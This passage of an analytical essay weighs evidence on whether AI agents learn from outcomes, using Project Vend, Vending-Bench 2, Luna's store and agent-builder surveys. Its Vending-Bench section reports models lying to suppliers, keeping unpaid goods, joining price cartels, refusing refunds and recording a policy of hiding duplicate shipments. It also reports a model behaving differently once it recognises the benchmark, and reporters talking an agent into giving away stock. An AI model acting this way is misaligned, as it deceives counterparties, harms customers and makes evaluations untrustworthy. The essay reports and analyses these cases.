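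At Karanam's talk, his host from Sequoia said that most companies building AI products probably have customer agreements that make this kind of learning very hard, and Karanam agreed completely. This admission is more credible than their predictions of success because it goes against their financial interests.

He proposes measuring the general patterns in customer data, generating artificial conversations with the same patterns, and training on those. This could work well for common requests. But an artificial set of refund conversations will include hidden card disputes only if somebody already knows they matter.

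### Paying for training, or waiting

Training a model on live results requires engineers and a system that connects what users do to what the model learns. Cursor's loop depends on many layers of its own software, and most companies have little of this. Karanam says his firm usually finds "a lot of work to be done" when it reviews a new customer's systems, and that many companies record an agent's main actions but discard the tool calls.

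For the refund shop, the cost far exceeds the benefit. If its agent resolved one percentage point more of its 10,000 monthly cases, staff would handle 100 fewer. At $5 a case, that would save $500 a month, which isn't enough to pay an engineer. A vendor can spread the same cost over millions of cases a week. Storing lessons in memory is much cheaper, but the shop still has to pay people to check them.

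Companies that use other firms' models can also wait for the next release, which requires no training team and no permission to use customer data. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted in Transformer, thinks scaling up current systems will eventually produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". Fin's lead over GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5 is small enough that one new general model could erase it, which is another reason to wait.

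There is also evidence against waiting for better general models. Fin reports that on complicated, multi-step requests, a newer specialised model achieved 15% more confirmed resolutions than Claude Sonnet 5, the best general model it tested for this work. Fin ran the comparison and sells the product, but if the figure is right, a specialised model can stay ahead as general ones improve. Waiting also does harm when the same error recurs every day. The shop shouldn't wait for next year's model to handle card disputes correctly when an employee could add a sentence about them to the agent's instructions today.

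### Which agents these pressures favour

Commercial pressures most clearly favour agents that a large vendor trains on results pooled from many customers and releases in tested versions. Customer service and coding suit this arrangement because both supply many cases and fairly quick feedback. The vendor can spread the cost of training across its customers, and each version stays fixed long enough to be tested. The arrangement also favours learning from outcomes the vendor can measure and charge for, such as whether a customer stopped replying, over those it can't, such as whether a refund was a mistake.

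A business's own knowledge is better kept in a memory or a set of instructions that its staff can read, correct and take to another vendor. The refund shop could rent a vendor's trained model, keep its own rule about card disputes and have an employee approve any new rules. It would get most of the benefit of its own lessons without training a model.

Agents whose weights change continuously and separately for each customer have the weakest commercial case. They have the least data to learn from, and the vendor has to test every copy. Karanam expects learning to become specific to each organisation and perhaps to each customer, but his company would sell the tools for it. The commercial case could become stronger if training and testing became much cheaper.

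When outcomes take years to arrive or each mistake is very expensive, a fixed agent with up-to-date rules usually makes more commercial sense than one that learns. If an insurer that guarantees roofs used a learning agent, a wrong lesson could affect thousands of contracts before the first roof leaked.

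## What agents in real use show

Most companies that run agents keep people closely involved in the agents' work. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom described a system in use or in a pilot. The study ran from April to November 2025. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and in 47% it takes fewer than five.

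Fourteen of the 20 teams use a provider's model without training it further. Five fine-tune a model on examples, at least for some clients, and one uses a model trained with reinforcement learning. The teams said that training takes a lot of work and that they would have to repeat it whenever they moved to a newer model.

An agent built on an unmodified model can still learn through changes to its instructions, but in 79% of the surveyed systems, developers write the instructions by hand or with a language model's help. Only 9% use a program such as GEPA to optimise them.

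People also do most of the checking. Of the 31 respondents who described how they evaluate their agents, 74% rely on human judgment and 52% use a language model as a judge, often together with people. With so few responses, the true share that relies on human judgment could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. Two of the interviewed teams have a model rate its confidence in each answer. Experts then review the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the confident ones, which is the kind of sampled audit the refund shop needs.

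Outcome feedback often arrives slowly. One team's agent helps doctors get insurers' approval for treatment, and the team finds out about mistakes when approvals are late or someone loses money. Developers therefore run most of the feedback loops in the study.

Pan and colleagues found many of their participants through their own professional networks, and they studied agents that had already reached users. Projects that failed earlier are missing, so the figures are better evidence of how teams get an agent into use than of how often they succeed.

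Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records of what agents did instead of asking developers. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls from their visible contents, and customers may have safeguards that Anthropic can't observe.

The average also doesn't show the large differences between jobs. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, so two of the refund agent's six main actions in the grinder case, the payment and the confirmation, were irreversible by that standard. In software engineering, which made up nearly half of the sample, a programmer can usually restore a file.

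In Claude Code, the median stretch of work without a pause lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile stretch grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

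Some of the learning therefore seems to be done by the user. A user who knows where the agent tends to go wrong can step in there and leave it alone elsewhere, even if the agent never changes. But people who stay for 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start, so the comparison doesn't prove that experience changed them.

These records end in early 2026, and use has grown since. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

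### A shop with a plain outcome

Profit is a clearer outcome than a customer's thumbs-up. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in businesses, let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for paying. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers over Anthropic's chat system. It could keep notes, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once.

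The shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, then sold them at a loss. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

Claudius also kept giving discounts. An employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when 99% of its customers worked there. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

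Claudius could see the outcome and had persistent memory, and in this case a customer had even told it what was wrong. Yet Anthropic concluded that it "did not reliably learn from these mistakes". Anthropic's published account doesn't establish whether Claudius failed to store the lesson, failed to retrieve it, or read it and still agreed to the next friendly request. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree.

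The bank balance was little help, because it couldn't show which sales had caused the loss.

### Who deserves the credit for the recovery

The second phase went much better. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. But Anthropic and Andon Labs had changed several things at once:

- They replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5.
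- The inventory system now always displayed what Claudius had paid for each item.
- Claudius got a customer database, a web browser, reminders, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering.
- New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request.
- A second agent, Seymour Cash, became its chief executive, and a third took over custom clothing.

The customers, who were Anthropic employees, had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts, which made the job easier regardless of any change in the agent.

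Anthropic considers the compulsory checks among the most effective changes, but is much less convinced that the chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, helped. After Seymour Cash started, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash denied over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots.

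A manager who tracked only discounts would have counted Seymour Cash as a success. The agents had found other ways to give money away.

Human redesign is the best-documented explanation for Claudius's improvement. The people running the trial read about sales below cost and hasty quotes, so they made costs visible to Claudius and required quotes to be checked. They, rather than Claudius, drew these lessons from outcomes and wrote them into the harness. Better models probably helped as well. There is little sign that Claudius improved through its own notes.

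To separate the effects of the new model and the new harness, Anthropic would have had to run the old and new models with each harness and similar customers. If the old model had made a profit with the new harness, for instance, most of the improvement would have come from the harness.

The recovery also depended on having honest customers. The agents had become good at dealing with them but were still easy to manipulate. Anthropic let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test both set-ups. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how agents running the newspaper's kiosk started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The reporters had talked the agent into giving away its whole inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

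### The same job in simulation

A simulation can test different models with the same harness and customers. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a vending machine to run for one simulated year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. Suppliers may cheat or go bankrupt, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over several runs.

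In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with about $8,000, and Gemini 3 Pro had just under $5,500. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515. The best score has risen by about $822 a month. A model can take notes during a run but starts the next run without them, so this progress comes from new models and not from experience in the job. The progress makes it more plausible that the newer models contributed to Claudius's recovery.

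The benchmark's designers calculate that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, far more than models have earned so far. Newer models don't always score higher. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares recent models and describes how they made their money.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
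| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six games against rivals |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most customer refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected cartels |

The balance doesn't include the cost of running the model, which is $810 per simulated year for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. After subtracting this cost and the starting $500, Astra's profit is $14,205 and Sol's is $13,824, so Astra's lead shrinks from $1,087 to $381.

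Even profit is therefore a proxy. It leaves out the supplier who lowered a price because of an invented quote and the customer who never got a refund. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had actually been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. Astra's result is evidence that a model can make the most money without lying, but the score would not have penalised it for lying.

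Grok 4.7 even made hiding duplicate shipments a written policy in its own notes. If it had kept those notes for its next job, it would have started with a dishonest rule. Someone who checked only the balance would have had no reason to look at the notes.

A score can also reflect how a model reacts to being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only twelfth in November 2026, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on Andon Labs' findings. The model recognised the benchmark and recalled details from its paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a set-up and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Its ranking is therefore doubtful evidence of how it would run a real machine.

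### A real store with rent to pay

Andon Labs opened a full-sized store in San Francisco in April 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, $100,000 and a credit card. Luna manages two human employees. The store's lease costs $7,500 a month, and the founders don't expect retail profits to pay for the experiment. They want to find out what such an agent can't yet do.

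After five months, just over $60,000 of the budget remained. Sales had brought in about $20,000, and running the AI had cost about the same, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). If the sales went back into the budget, the store had spent about $60,000. Five months' rent was $37,500, so after rent and the AI bill, only about $2,500 of that spending was left to cover stock and two people's wages. That isn't enough, so some costs were probably paid from other funds, and the true loss is likely to be well over $40,000.

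Some of the causes are visible, such as Luna pricing a history of the atomic bomb at $48 when the usual price is $25. Andon Labs also had to intervene several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law unless the staff checked for compliance themselves.

The founders are relying on better models to make the store profitable. Co-founder Lukas Petersson said in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that they would switch to each new model as it came out, and that models could become good enough during the three-year lease. This may work, but a new model can't use information about which products sold poorly in this neighbourhood last summer unless Luna's records include it.

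*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes similar trouble at a café run by Andon Labs. The café's agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were spoiling, Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. Every order had gone through, and the mistakes were obvious only to people in the kitchen.

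Results from AI-run online businesses are no better so far. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 real businesses that AI models invented and ran. By early December 2026, each had lost between $18 and $503. Together they had made 12 sales and lost $2,742. New businesses often lose money at first, so these figures are weak evidence of how the agents will do in the long run. But they suggest that finding real customers is much harder than selling to simulated ones, whose demand follows a formula.

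### Late for 17 of 23 shifts

One of Luna's failures, forgetting a lateness policy it had written, would have been easy to catch. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after somebody reminded it of the policy.

Luna was friendly to late employees. When one said they would be late, it answered that there was no stress and that anyone waiting outside would survive for a few minutes. By September, according to etailment, 27 late arrivals had passed without a warning. Each reply was reasonable for a single late arrival, and the problem became visible only when someone looked at all of them together.

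Nobody had much reason to complain, either. A late employee is unlikely to report a lenient manager, and the grinder's owner is unlikely to report a refund she wasn't owed. A staff survey would probably have rated Luna highly.

A simple program could have compared each arrival with the rota, counted the late ones, and shown Luna the policy after an employee's third. If the lateness was spread evenly, that would have been around the fourth shift, 19 shifts before the end of the record. The employee would have had an early warning and a chance to keep the job.

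The check doesn't require learning. It only has to keep the count outside the agent's memory, where counts tend to go wrong, and show the agent the result while it can still act. A fixed agent with this check would probably have handled the case better than a learning agent that lost track of its own rule.

### What fixed agents achieve without learning on the job

The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents' work on real paid freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in its announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 that the model scored 41.3% at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

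Fable 5.2 is a fixed release, and nothing it learned in training came from doing these projects for these clients. An agent can therefore do valuable professional work without learning on the job, contrary to the strongest version of the case for learning agents. New releases raised the success rate by almost 39 percentage points in thirteen months.

Learning from outcomes may still improve an agent's work. The index tests whether an agent can complete a project from its brief, but not whether its twentieth project for a client goes better than its first, or whether the client discovers a fault three months after delivery. A freelancer who remembers that a client hates a certain typeface has an advantage that the index can't measure. Nearly 59% of the projects fell short of the professional standard, and a version of Fable 5.2 that learns might have done better, but the index doesn't test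 one.

A model that scores well on one kind of work may score poorly on another. Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra on freelance projects but far below it on Vending-Bench 2. Upgrading the model can even break an agent that used to work, so one team that Pan and colleagues interviewed keeps old models running alongside new ones.

In the refund shop, an agent with a better model might ask about card disputes, but it would still lack any facts about the shop that nobody had given it. Fixed agents are improving rapidly, which reduces the number of mistakes that only outcome feedback can reveal but doesn't eliminate them.

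### Resolution rates and returning customers

Vendors of customer-service agents count resolutions for billing, which should make it easier to track whether the agents improve over time. Fin's resolution rate, for example, has reportedly risen by about one percentage point a month. A rising rate doesn't by itself show that customers are better off, because some whose cases were counted as resolved may have given up.

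Repeat contacts would be a useful second measure. Suppose an agent's resolution rate rises from 66% to 76% over ten months. In the same period, the share of "resolved" customers who write again about the same problem within a month rises from 10% to 20%. The share of cases that stay resolved is then

0.66 × 0.90 = 59.4% before, and 0.76 × 0.80 = 60.8% after

Almost all of the ten-point improvement has disappeared. If repeat contacts had stayed at 10%, the share would have risen to 68.4%, and the vendor could fairly claim most of the improvement.

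A shop can do this calculation with its own records if it links each customer's new messages to their earlier ones. It should also survey a random sample of customers, including those who left without replying, because satisfaction scores from people who chose to answer would miss many who gave up.

Internal assistants have the same gap between what is easy to measure and what matters. NVIDIA's NVInfo serves over 30,000 employees. Shukla and colleagues emphasise the accuracy and speed of two of its components before and after an update. A lower share of bad ratings after the update would be more direct evidence that employees got better answers, and a drop in repeated questions would be even stronger evidence.

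### How strong the evidence is

A controlled comparison is the best evidence that learning caused an improvement, because the versions with and without learning run under similar conditions at the same time. The difference in a before-and-after comparison can also reflect new models, new tools and different customers. Surveys can show what people do but not whether it works, and anecdotes can show only that something is possible.

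The grades in the table show how much each source can establish about whether learning on the job improves an agent. By this standard, the evidence from live use is strongest for Cursor and Lyft, but in both cases the company that built the system also measured it.

| Evidence | Design | Who measured it | Strength on this question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's test of Composer | Controlled comparison with live users | Cursor, which sells the agent | Fairly strong, although the gains were small and Cursor published no sample sizes |
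| Lyft's matching system | Controlled comparison, switching whole regions | Lyft, which uses the system | Fairly strong, although the new system differed in more than its ability to learn |
| Banking requests with and without memory | Controlled comparison in simulation | Tablan and colleagues, whose company makes the memory | Strong for repeated requests, weak for new ones |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Controlled comparison of models in simulation | Andon Labs | None directly, but good evidence that a better model can help without learning between runs |
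| Remote Labor Index | The same test for successive models | Mazeika and colleagues in 2025, Anthropic's announcement in 2026 | None directly, but strong evidence that fixed agents can improve greatly between releases |
| Project Vend | Before and after, one business | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Weak, because the model, tools, instructions and customers all changed |
| NVInfo's retraining | Before and after, two components | Shukla and colleagues at NVIDIA | Moderate for learning led by people, none for automatic learning |
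| Fin's resolution rate | Before and after, many businesses | Fin, which charges per resolution | Weak, because better models and help articles could also explain the rise |
| Interviews and survey of agent builders | Survey | Pan and colleagues, mostly university researchers | None on results, but good evidence of how teams build and check agents |
| Claude Code and customers' tool calls | Usage records | Anthropic, with Claude classifying the data | Weak, because users, tasks and models changed together |
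| Luna's store and Mona's café | Anecdote | Andon Labs and journalists | Very weak, but useful for finding failures that a benchmark might miss |
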